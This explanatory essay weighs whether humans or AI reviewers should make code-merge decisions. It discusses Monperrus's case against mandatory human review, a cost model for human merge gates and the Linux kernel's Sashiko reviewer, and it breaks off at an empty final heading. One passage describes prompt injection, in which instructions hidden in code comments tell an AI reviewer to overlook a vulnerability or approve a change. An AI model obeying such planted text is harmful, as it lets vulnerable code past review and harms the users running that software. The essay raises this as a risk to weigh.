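# Who should make the final merge decision when AI reviews code better than people do

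## What a merge decision is and what human review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to software, usually before it takes effect. Its formal history begins in 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described the code inspection, an in-person meeting where the author and reviewers went through the code together. Inspections found defects but were slow and hard to schedule. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg et al., 2018), a study of the practice at Google, recounts how most organisations have since moved to a lighter process. A colleague now opens the change in a web tool when convenient, comments on particular lines and approves it with a click.

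The merge decision is the decision, made after review, whether a change goes into the shared codebase. Teams usually leave it to people. But language model systems now read changes and report defects too, and some teams let them approve or block changes themselves, so a company has to choose who or what makes the final decision.

### One change, from writing to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop notices that some refunds come out a cent short. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores every past version, and the official current version is called the main branch. The developer corrects the calculation on a separate branch, where nobody else's work depends on it, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that goes through checks and approval before it is merged into the main branch. Engineers at Meta call a pull request a "diff" and say "land" instead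 of "merge". The pull request shows the old lines beside the new ones, with the developer's note on what changed and why.

Automated checks usually come before human review. A server builds the changed program and runs tests, which are small programs that compare, for example, the refund calculated for a known order with the correct amount. Static analysers search the code for common mistakes without running it; Google's system had 110 of them by 2018. If a test fails, the developer can fix the change before a colleague spends time on it.

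Then a reviewer reads it. They might ask why the code rounds up, or point out that the same faulty calculation appears in the invoicing code. The developer answers or revises, the reviewer looks again and approves, and someone merges the change into the main branch. This exchange is usually short. Sadowski and colleagues found that over 80% of changes at Google went through at most one round of resolving comments.

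After merging new code, many companies release it to a small share of users, watch for errors, and only then extend it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the team reverts the change by merging another one that undoes it. Two common measures of how well a review process works are the revert rate (the share of merged changes that a team later undoes) and the number of production incidents (failures in running software that affect users or operations). Holkeri (2026), in *Should humans still review all your code?*, argues that a single pull request carries lower stakes when a team can release gradually and roll back in minutes, but not when a mistake means a compliance violation or a safety problem. Refunds fall somewhere in between, because a revert restores the old code but does not bring back money the shop has already paid out wrongly.

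### Reviewing, approving and merging

These are separate acts, and different parties can perform them. Google separates them unusually finely. Before a change enters its codebase, another engineer must confirm that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims, and mark it "LGTM", for "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language must confirm that the code follows the language's conventions. One reviewer often gives all three approvals. An author with the right standing can supply the second and third, but authors cannot give themselves the LGTM. Auditors call this restriction segregation of duties, which means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. *Critique*, an account of Google's review tool by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs,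 describes how the author, not the reviewer, commits the change once it has the approvals.

Outside companies with their own tools, a hosting platform such as GitHub enforces the rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can require a set number of approving reviews from people with write permission before anyone merges into the main branch. The administrator can also name code owners who must approve any change to their files, and can require particular automated checks to pass. Another setting requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest revision to approve it, which stops an author from getting a harmless change approved and then adding something else. Once a pull request meets every condition, GitHub can merge it automatically, so the last human action may be an approval given hours earlier.

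A human merge gate is a rule that no change merges until a person has approved it. GitHub supports such a gate but does not require one. Since GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021), a team can require a pull request for every change without requiring a review. By default, the restrictions do not apply to administrators. Software with write permission can report the result of a required check, so a team could let an AI reviewer block merges while people keep the power to approve. The team could also drop the approval requirement and leave the AI's check as the only judgement on the code. Even before AI, not every company had a hard gate. Microsoft's review tool, CodeFlow, did not stop authors from submitting changes without approval, according to Sadowski and colleagues.

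Even with strict merge rules, GitHub can't confirm that the person using an authorised account read the change before clicking "approve". Engineers call it rubber-stamping when someone approves a change without checking it closely enough to find a defect.

### What review is for, and what it delivered before AI

Most accounts of code review give it four purposes: finding defects, spreading knowledge so that more than one person can repair a given piece of code, keeping the code to a common standard that a stranger can follow, and attaching a person's name to the change. Holkeri writes that when a colleague agrees that an approach is good, the author and reviewer share responsibility for it from then on. An AI reviewer may flag bugs, Holkeri adds, but "nobody is putting their name next to an opinion".

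Researchers compared these purposes with results well before language models could review code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those pointed to small logical slips, such as a case the author had overlooked, and five comments were about security. The largest group of comments, at 29%, concerned improvements to readability, consistency and the like, followed by questions and answers about what the change was meant to do.

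Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to reviewers' limited understanding of the code. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding of a change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. A reviewer without that understanding can still comment on formatting, and one senior developer had seen colleagues do this while missing security problems in the same code.

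Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions from Microsoft, with about 15% of comments indicating a possible defect and at least half concerning long-term maintainability. Code authors judged a third of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third review of it. Reviewing took considerable time, at six hours per developer per week, and the median wait for all the necessary approvals was about 24 hours.

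The title of that paper claims more than its figures support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of review comments that identify defects does not show what share of the defects reviewers caught. If 15 of 100 comments identify real defects, the reviewers caught nearly all of the defects if the changes contained 16, but only one in ten if they contained 150. For choosing between people and AI, the useful number is the conditional catch rate, which is the share of the defects missed by the AI reviewer that a human reviewer then catches. No study from before AI reviewers could have measured it.

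One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that others could understand. By 2018, the median change, among some nine million, had one reviewer and cleared review in under four hours, and developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. All 44 developers who answered a survey considered review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. At that rate, review would find roughly 900 bugs a day across Google's 20,000 changes each working day. The sample is far too small to support that estimate, but the calculation shows how review can rarely find a bug in any one change and still find many bugs overall.

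Most of the changes drew no comment beyond the approval. That might be rubber-stamping, or it might equally reflect how small the changes were. The median change modified 24 lines, and over a tenth modified only one. Review logs alone are not enough to tell which.

The evidence for the other purposes is thinner. Google's developers had seen many more files than they had edited, and newcomers received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Both findings fit the idea that review teaches people the codebase, but they don't prove it. None of these studies tried to measure the value of having a person's name on a merge, though managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that review kept anyone from changing the code "secretly". Google also describes authors taking extra care because they know a colleague will look, an effect that comment counts would miss.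 The older research doesn't show whether an AI reviewer prompts the same care.

### Why the question is pressing now

Those studies assumed that a person had written the code. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). At the AI company Anthropic the share had reached 90% by the time it filed to go public in October, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Such percentages are crude, and nobody has a reliable one for the whole industry. By October Pichai no longer found the measure useful, Fraga reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido* (2026).

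The volume matters more to reviewers than the share. Holkeri's employer, Swarmia, sells software that tracks engineering work, and in its sample of more than 1,450 organisations the median number of lines per pull request roughly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a similar rise at Meta and earlier research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review. With more code and limited time for review, reviewers have to skim, let changes queue, or leave the decision to someone or something else. Holkeri says he keeps meeting organisations where no person has read some or most of the code that gets merged. But in Houck's own research, developers welcomed AI that flags risky changes and rejected AI that merges on its own or takes final accountability.

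AI authorship also changes the reviewer's role. If an AI agent wrote a fix and the developer only glanced at it, the reviewer may be the first person to think it through, rather than the second, as they would be if the developer had written it by hand.

### Who could hold the decision

There are five main candidates, and they differ most in what happens when no person gets round to looking.

- **A second person.** The change waits until a colleague approves it. This is Google's normal rule, and delay is the cost of inattention.
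- **The author alone.** The developer merges once the automated checks pass, perhaps with an AI reviewer's report to hand. For AI-written code, "author" here means whoever instructed the AI and submitted the result.
- **An AI with a human veto period.** The AI approves, and the change merges after a fixed delay unless someone objects. Silence counts as consent.
- **An AI with human review after the merge.** This has older relatives. Some open-source projects let trusted contributors commit first and receive review later, and Google allows the same in emergencies. A late reviewer can still have the change reverted, though users may already be running it.
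- **An AI alone.** No person looks at the individual change unless something breaks. People still choose the tests, the AI reviewer and the kinds of change it may approve.

One company can use several of these at once by sorting changes into risk tiers, which set who must approve a change according to how much harm it could do. Some of the teams Holkeri describes keep strict review for payments, authentication and infrastructure and let lower-risk changes through on automated checks alone. The sorting also takes judgement, because a change like the refund fix looks trivial at one line long but moves customers' money.

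## The proposal to end mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wants most teams to stop requiring a person to approve each merge. He argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that coding agents can now do the reviewer's job. A coding agent is a language model system that reads a repository, edits files, runs the tests and keeps trying until they pass. Under his proposal, agents would review every pull request and approve the ordinary ones, such as bug fixes, small features and updates to outside libraries. A person would step in only when the agents reported uncertainty or when a change crossed a set risk threshold.

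Monperrus bases his argument on other people's results and ran no new experiment. An earlier draft on his website listed the research that was still missing, starting with a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers on changes with known defects. Without one, he wrote, "claims about agent superiority or inferiority rest on proxy evidence". The June 2026 version reaches the same conclusion but omits the list.

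### The three claims

Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, at lower cost and greater volume. He takes his list of purposes from Bacchelli and Bird. It differs from the usual four by leaving out attaching a person's name to the change and adding keeping the team aware of what is changing. He says human reviewers mostly catch surface slips, while an agent can trace how data moves through the program and check every commit against the full test suite. Formatting tools already enforce the simpler style rules, and agents can also check naming and idiom. An agent can check for known classes of vulnerability more systematically than a developer reading a change once. To share knowledge, it can write an explanation and update the documentation at merge time, where a busy colleague might leave one rushed comment.

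Monperrus's main evidence is SWE-bench, a test built from real issues in open-source Python projects. The best systems went from resolving 1.7% of the issues to more than 70% in about two years. But a SWE-bench task gives the agent a description of the problem to fix, while a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong without one. Monperrus relies mostly on papers from 2022 and 2023 for evidence about review itself, and these are too old to show much about current agents. He also doesn't argue separately about team awareness, which would still depend on somebody reading the agent's summary of a change.

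In practice, agents have done a narrower job than the one he describes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared feedback from agents and people and found that over 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. People also commented on testing, on understanding the change and on things a colleague ought to know. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents. Configuration may explain some of this, since a tool its vendor set up to find bugs will mostly comment on bugs.

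John Allspaw, who writes for the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, objects to dividing review into functions. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026), he uses the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person if it can perform each listed function. His best example is an experienced engineer who reads a change and says "I don't understand this", which is a finding because the code may be too complex or its intent unclear. A language model will process the code either way and can't supply the same signal. A reviewer's confusion is an early warning if people will have to repair the code during an outage, but it counts for less if agents do all the maintenance.

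Monperrus's second claim is that the common compromise, in which agents write the code and people must review it, gives only the appearance of assurance. Review used to be an independent check by one person on another's work. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain errors that only a full test run or a systematic trace of the data would expose. The reviewer sees plausible code and passing tests, finds real scrutiny too tiring, and approves. As the queue grows, reviewers hurry, which weakens the check further.

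The bottleneck is real, as even people who reject his remedy agree. His charge of rubber-stamping needs better support. He cites a 2015 Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates agents that write code. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) describes interviews in which reviewers questioned AI-written changes as hard as those from other developers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed code by other people. Longer discussion doesn't prove that reviewers found more defects, though, and measuring that requires an experiment.

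The third claim is that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Monperrus writes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that feedback routinely takes more than a day. As agents improve, they miss fewer defects that a person would have caught, but the person's review takes just as long. He says the point at which the benefit no longer justifies that time "has already been reached".

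He gives no estimate of the benefit, and his costs are on the high side. He cites the Google study for the hours, but its weekly figure is under 8% of a 40-hour week, and most reviews at Google finished the same day. His figures fit Microsoft in 2015 better. He also calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". But when Chenyang Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best one took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per change, and they warn that agents' behaviour varies from run to run. An AI review is still far cheaper than a developer's time, so his claim depends on what the developer would have caught.

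### The exceptions, and five objections

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

That last exception could cover a lot of ordinary work. Graphite, a company that sells an AI reviewer, points out that a well-equipped agent might search the codebase, old pull requests and the company's chat, and still not know how the product plan changed after a meeting with an important customer. Results from Chenyang Yang and colleagues support this point. In open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs they studied were visible in the changed lines. In two large repositories at one company, the share was 22.8%, and detection rates were up to 25.5% lower. They conclude that teams can do without human review only for narrow, low-consequence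 changes. For the rest, they recommend using AI reviewers as extra colleagues, with an accountable person making the final decision. In principle this is close to Monperrus's position, since he also keeps people for high-risk changes, but they disagree about how many changes need human review.

One of the five objections Monperrus answers is that a person who is unsure about a change usually says so, while an agent may miss a defect and approve without comment. He proposes running several independent agents, requiring them to agree before sign-off, and training them to abstain when they don't know. Requiring agreement would catch more defects if the agents miss different ones, but it would also block more good changes, because any one agent's false alarm could stop a merge.

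He also considers the risk that a model misses the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. He would give security sign-off to specialised models, which helps only to the extent that they catch vulnerabilities that the model that wrote the code would miss.

Prompt injection worries Monperrus more. An attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text in the code, telling it to overlook a vulnerability or approve the change. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence and asks organisations to take the threat seriously. This is a large concession, because his proposal would let agents approve changes alone, and an attacker who fooled the AI would no longer have to get past a person to merge the code.

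He accepts the critics' point that architecture needs human judgement, but argues that this judgement belongs in design documents, decision records and dedicated reviews. The older studies show that pull request reviewers rarely assessed architecture anyway.

The remaining objection concerns ethics and accountability. An agent may not notice that a change to data collection violates users' privacy, and legal frameworks assume that a named person made the decision. Monperrus assigns ethical scrutiny to the stage where a team sets requirements and to monitoring after release. Monperrus's earlier draft compares AI reviewers to the tests and scanners that already block releases without a named person behind each verdict. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those tools can mostly only block a change, and under a human merge gate a person must still approve it. Monperrus wants to automate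 that approval. The same draft accepts that liability rules would need updating for cases where an agent approves a change that then causes harm.

### The case for a person at the merge button

A year earlier, GitHub had argued that developers "will always own the merge button" because whoever presses it is accountable for the code, whether or not a model wrote it. GitHub expected three tasks to stay with people even as models improve: weighing architectural trade-offs, teaching junior colleagues, and deciding whether a feature should exist. Graphite describes AI review as "fuzzy CI". CI, or continuous integration, automatically builds and tests every change, and on this view an AI reviewer is a more sophisticated test whose warnings a person still has to judge. Graphite argues that after an incident, the team turns to whoever wrote the code and whoever approved it. If a model wrote the code,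 more of the responsibility falls on the approver.

Both companies sell AI review, so they have some reason to reassure developers that their jobs are safe. Their argument is also limited to who is accountable for a bad change. A person can be accountable for code they never read, and users are no better protected as a result.

GitHub has since softened its position. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, available from September 1, that lets approvals from its AI assistant, Copilot, count towards a repository's required approvals. The setting is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to particular files, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. With the setting on, a developer may still do the merging, but if the repository requires only one approval, no second person needs to have reviewed the change.

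Brian Houck and Rachel Laycock discuss what review is for. Houck, a researcher at the software-measurement company DX, argues that it was never only about defects, because teams also use it to share knowledge, build collective ownership and show junior engineers how experienced ones think. He thinks AI should take over the routine parts so that human review becomes more valuable. He also blames part of the overload on old habits. In a 2016 Microsoft study he cites, only 26% of developers said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review. Small, well-explained changes would help any reviewer, human or AI.

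Laycock, chief technology officer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had argued with Houck on a conference panel. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) agrees that those benefits matter but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to pursue them. Two engineers who work through a problem together learn more from each other than one does from reading the other's solution. A team that designs together can settle the architecture before any person or agent writes code, then encode the important constraints as automated checks. Laycock would keep "review by exception" for changes such as those that cross a security boundary or could do widespread damage, and for any change the team isn't confident about.

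Laycock and Monperrus would both end mandatory review, but Laycock is unenthusiastic about an AI playing the human reviewer's part, which would be "automating the ceremony". Laycock wants people to spend more time together earlier. Neither Laycock nor Houck offers measurements of whether pairing and joint design replace what review taught people, though it seems plausible for teams that do them. A company that removes mandatory review without adopting pairing would lose that learning, and Monperrus warns that teams will need pair programming and mentoring to make up for the lost conversations. Joint design also happens before the code exists, so somebody or something still has to notice if an agent departs from the agreed design.

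### When a human merge gate pays for itself

Monperrus's cost claim can be tested with a formula. Suppose an AI reviewer has already checked a change, and the team is deciding whether a person should look too. Let p be the chance that the change contains a serious defect, and m the share of such defects that the AI misses. Let k be the human reviewer's conditional catch rate. L is the loss if a serious defect gets through. Finally, c is the cost of the gate per change, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any good changes wrongly blocked. Judged purely as a filter for defects, a human merge gate pays when

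**p × m × k × L > c**

The left side is the average loss that the person prevents per change. To take an example with invented numbers, if p is 2%, one change in 50 contains a serious defect. If m is 10%, the AI misses one in ten of those, so one change in 500 is still defective after the AI's review. If k is 20%, a person catches a fifth of what remains, or one defect in every 2,500 changes. At $50 per change, the team spends 2,500 × $50 = $125,000 to catch one defect. The gate saves money if such a defect would cost more than $125,000.

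Keeping p, m and c the same, the result varies enormously with the other two:

| Situation | k | L | Loss prevented per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 20% | $125,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Rubber-stamping | 0% | any amount | $0 | up to $50 |
| Cheap rollback | 20% | $2,000 | $0.80 | $50 |
| Payments | 20% | $1,000,000 | $400 | $50 |

When k is zero, the gate prevents no losses, so it isn't justified even for a change that could bankrupt the company. Rubber-stamping a change may cost less than $50, since a click takes seconds, but the change can still wait hours for the click. k could also be zero without rubber-stamping, because an AI reviewer might become so good that the few defects it misses are ones people can't see. Giving reviewers fewer changes and more time for each might cure rubber-stamping, but it wouldn't help them catch those defects.

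Easy rollback lowers L, the loss from a defect. With gradual release and quick reverts, most serious defects will do little damage before someone stops them. If the loss is $2,000, the team in the example would spend $50 on human review to save an average of 80 cents. A revert does much less to limit the loss for payment code, such as the online shop's refund fix. With $1 million at stake, a reviewer who caught only one in 40 of the defects the AI missed would save enough on average to cover the cost of the review.

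Monperrus may well be right about many routine changes. But there is no single crossover point, because one company can have changes on both sides of it at the same time. His risk threshold accounts for this variation better than his general claim does.

Human review also has to be better value than the next cheapest check. If a second AI reviewer caught the same fifth of the missed defects for $3, it would break even at a loss of $7,500 per defect, compared with $125,000 for human review. Whether it would catch that many depends on how often AI reviewers miss the same defects.

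The formula leaves out some of what review does. Authors may take more care when they know a colleague will look at their code, so removing the gate could raise p. The formula also omits Houck's benefits. If a review teaches the team something worth $50, it pays for itself even when k is zero. If the team follows Laycock and gets that teaching from pairing instead, the defects the gate catches and the care it encourages have to justify its cost.

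### Why a better AI reviewer can still leave k above zero

An AI reviewer can find more defects than people do and still miss some that people catch. Chenyang Yang and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate. They collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each change containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which someone found later. The best AI reviewer, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. The AI and the human reviewers together caught 82.1%.

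Out of every 100 bugs, the AI missed about 28, and people caught about 10 of those, so k is roughly 36%, even though the AI was the better reviewer overall. Using these values of m and k in the invented example would cut the break-even loss from $125,000 to about $25,000.

This k is probably too high for the formula. It depends on the even split between bugs found before and after merging, which the researchers chose when they sampled, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found. More importantly, p and L refer to serious defects, but in the same data, people did relatively well on problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers did better on severe bugs. The extra bugs a person catches are therefore likely to be milder than average.

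The AI's own miss rate, m, is also hard to estimate. In the same tests it fell from about 52% to 28% between the leading models of February and July 2026, which supports Monperrus's view of the trend. But *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that even the strongest systems tested detected only about a third of known defects, and that Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, detected 8.1%. In both sets of tests, m is well above the 10% in the example, which makes mandatory human review easier to justify if k does not fall.

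For some changes, AI misses nearly everything that people raise. Wenhao Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. One careless line can alter everything an agent does afterwards, and no compiler or test can check whether an instruction is true or still needed. One file had an instruction to build with a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist. The researchers checked 1,962 concerns from past human reviews and ran three AI reviewers on the same changes, which found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns.

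Many of those concerns were about completeness or necessity, so they weren't all serious defects, and the comparison leaves out problems that the AI caught and people overlooked. Still, it suggests that a careful person could add a great deal on these files. But Wenhao Yang and colleagues found that 71.9% of the changes to instruction files received no substantive review from anyone, and when people did review them, they simply approved them 18.9% of the time.

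## The Linux kernel: AI finds missed bugs, and a person signs

AI reviewers missed almost all the concerns that people raised about agents' instruction files, but there is evidence that they can find bugs people miss in the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's web servers and, inside Android, most of its phones. An AI reviewer called Sashiko now reads the changes that developers propose to the kernel. In its makers' test, it found about half of 1,000 bugs that people had let through. Sashiko still can't approve a change. A person has to sign every one, and the kernel's rules forbid AI agents to sign.

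Kernel developers mostly work by email. They send each proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list, where anyone can comment on it. Each area of the kernel, such as networking or memory management, has maintainers who decide which patches to accept. They pass the accepted patches up to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and still merges changes into the official version. This is a human merge gate, though it depends more on trust between maintainers than on settings in a tool like GitHub.

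### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Gushchin (2026) presented Sashiko, an AI system that reviews Linux kernel patches, to kernel developers on March 17 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko reads every patch on the main kernel mailing list and several others, and at launch it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Google, where Gushchin works, pays for the computing. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux, owns Sashiko's code.

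The project's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists eleven stages of review. The model first assesses the patch's purpose and whether its design makes sense, then checks that the code matches the author's description. The next five stages each search for one type of defect: errors in execution flow, misuse of memory, tasks that interfere with each other, security holes, and mistakes in how the code controls hardware.

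In a "use after free", a typical memory defect, one part of the kernel frees a block of memory and another part keeps using it. Something else may have stored data there by then, so the machine may crash, or an attacker may be able to take it over. The two parts can be in different files, so a person who reads only the changed lines will easily miss the connection.

In the last four stages, the model merges duplicate concerns, weighs each one against any reasons it found for dismissing it, checks the remaining ones against the code again, and writes an email with comments beside the relevant lines.

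Chris Mason, another kernel developer, wrote the original instructions, which include notes on particular parts of the kernel. Gushchin says even a short list of things that are hard to grasp from the code alone can help the model find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms, but some parts of the kernel have few such notes. Results also vary from run to run, so a second review of the same patch may find a bug that the first missed.

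### The test on bugs that people missed

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the change that introduced it. Testers can use these lines to find changes with known bugs, then run an AI reviewer on those changes and see whether it reports the bugs.

Gushchin used 1,000 recent fixes to test Sashiko, without filtering out the hard ones, and it found 53% of the bugs. The project's documentation and the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* report 53.6%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points either way. The rate had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier, and Gushchin credits the rise to improvements in the models, review procedure and instructions. Sashiko may be unable to find some of the remaining bugs, because reading a patch rarely reveals a performance problem or a tricky build failure.

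These measurements come from the system's own makers. Some of the fixes may also have been in the model's training data, though using recent fixes reduces that risk.

Gushchin expected some readers to find 53% unimpressive, and pointed out that human reviewers had missed 100% of these bugs. The project's documentation goes further and describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above human level. The comparison is unfair to human reviewers because the test includes only bugs that got past them, so they would score zero however good they were. When a reviewer spots a bug on the mailing list, the author fixes the patch before it is merged, so that bug never enters the test.

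The omission matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep human review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of patches contains 100 bugs, and that people catch 60 and miss 40. At Sashiko's measured rate, it finds about 21 of the 40. The test gives no information about how many of the other 60 it would find, and the answer could be 55 or 20:

| | Sashiko finds 55 of the 60 | Sashiko finds 20 of the 60 |
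|---|---|---|
| Bugs people catch | 60 | 60 |
| Bugs Sashiko finds | 76 | 41 |
| Bugs Sashiko misses | 24 | 59 |
| Missed bugs that people catch | 5 | 40 |
| Conditional catch rate | 21% | 68% |

Gushchin's result fits both columns. In the left column, Sashiko is the better reviewer and people add little. In the right column, people are better, and a project that stopped using human reviewers would let 40 more bugs through.

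Chenyang Yang and colleagues' test on open-source changes also includes bugs that people caught, which made up 50 of every 100. The best AI reviewer found 71.9 of every 100 bugs, and the AI and people together found 82.1. The AI therefore found 32.1 of the 50 bugs that people missed (64%) and 39.8 of the 50 that people caught (80%). The 64% corresponds to Sashiko's 53.6%, but it comes from a newer model and different projects. The 80% suggests that bugs people notice are also easier for AI to find, so the left column is probably closer to the truth.

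We can also use those two rates to estimate roughly whether the AI or people are better overall. If people catch a share h of the bugs before the merge, the AI finds 80% of that share and 64% of the rest. On bugs like these, the AI is therefore the better single reviewer as long as h is below about 76%. This estimate ignores false alarms and bugs that nobody has found yet, and h is unknown for the kernel.

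### False alarms, and who has to answer them

Sashiko's makers have much weaker evidence on false alarms than on detection. In the documentation, they estimate the false-alarm rate as "well within 20% range" from limited manual checks, and say that most of the disputed comments fall in a grey zone. Gushchin says Sashiko is rarely completely wrong but sometimes nitpicks or raises too many minor points. Gushchin also asked for help building a collection of patches known to be faultless, since any complaint about them would be a false alarm.

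Two days after the announcement, Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory management code, proposed requiring patch authors in that area to respond to Sashiko's comments. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes how Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers there objected. Morton's rule would have let AI delay a merge without letting it authorise one. It would also have made an author, and often a maintainer too, deal with every false alarm.

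Morton pointed out that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews found an actual bug. Stoakes replied that this figure counted whole reviews rather than single comments, according to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a set of notes by someone who works on Linux at Microsoft. If a review has five comments, each with the same independent chance of being right, a 60% chance that at least one is right means each has only about a one-in-six chance. Real comments aren't independent and reviews vary in length, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the same reviews could impress Morton and annoy Stoakes.

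It may also explain the gap between maintainers' complaints and the 20% figure. The makers would count an accurate comment as correct, even if a busy maintainer would complain that it wasn't worth an email.

Stoakes was open to using the tool. In a reply to the announcement (2026), the maintainer mentions already checking Sashiko's website and thinks its reviews will "probably soon" be good enough to send out by email, once the false alarm rate has come down "a fair bit". By August, Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, had secured a budget for AI review through Meta and was running several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings. Posch (2026) reports this in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* but gives no figures on whether it worked.

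In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) worries about the dependence on donors. Google once gave kernel developers free phones and later stopped, and Corbet expects the free use of AI models to end too. If maintainers have grown used to AI review by then, they may have lost some of their own ability to review. Detection rates would not reveal this loss. The risk of it is a reason to keep people reviewing even where they currently find few bugs that the AI misses.

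### How AI and human review comments compare

Two studies from 2026 compare AI and human reviewers across many projects, but neither measures how many bugs each side catches.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub. They focused on those where reviewers left comments but no formal approval or rejection. When only people had commented, 804 of 1,176 pull requests (68.4%) were merged. When only automated reviewers had commented, 127 of 281 (45.2%) were. Authors or projects abandoned 21.6% of the pull requests with only human comments and 34.9% of those with only automated comments.

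They then examined the 98 abandoned pull requests that only automated reviewers had seen. They searched the comments for keywords on topics such as crashes, security, performance and architecture, checked the matches by hand, and treated the rest as noise. In 59 of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments passed this filter. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI should support human reviewers, not replace them.

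The conclusion may be right, but this evidence for it is weak. A reviewer who stops bad changes lowers the merge rate, so a low rate doesn't show that the reviews were poor. Maintainers also choose what to look at. They may comment on the pull requests they want and leave the others to a bot, which would produce the same gap even if both kinds of reviewer were equally good. The study scored neither comments by people nor comments on merged changes, so it can't show that noise caused the abandonment. The busiest of the 13 bots, with 36 of the 98 pull requests, mainly posts alerts from GitHub's code scanning, so the label "AI reviewer" is also loose here.

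The other study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, is much larger. Across 278,790 review conversations, Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopt people's code suggestions far more often than agents'. Adoption is a better measure of usefulness than merging. An earlier analysis that Chowdhury and Ferdous cited found a similar difference, with developers addressing 60% of comments from people and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from automated reviewers. Still, a developer may ignore a correct comment from a bot because ignoring a bot is easier and less rude than ignoring a colleague. These figures also provide little information about bugs that neither people nor automated reviewers mentioned.

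AI detection rates depend heavily on the test. On October 11, Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, queried the results of GitHub's ReviewBench benchmark. The top entry, a version of GitHub's own Copilot reviewer, found 26% of the confirmed issues, and 87.8% of what it reported was correct. Its detection rate was about half of Sashiko's and close to a third of the best result from Chenyang Yang and colleagues. Some of the difference comes from the models, but a lot must come from which bugs the testers chose.

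There is good evidence that AI reviewers find a large share of the coding bugs that people let through. They probably find more bugs than people do, at least where the evidence is in the code, and Chenyang Yang and colleagues found them strongest on severe bugs. The makers of Sashiko haven't published its results by type of defect, so outsiders can't tell whether its 53.6% comes mostly from memory errors, locking mistakes or something else. There is no good evidence that AI is better than people at judging whether a change is necessary or suits a project's plans, and the results on instruction files suggest it is worse.

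### What a signature certifies

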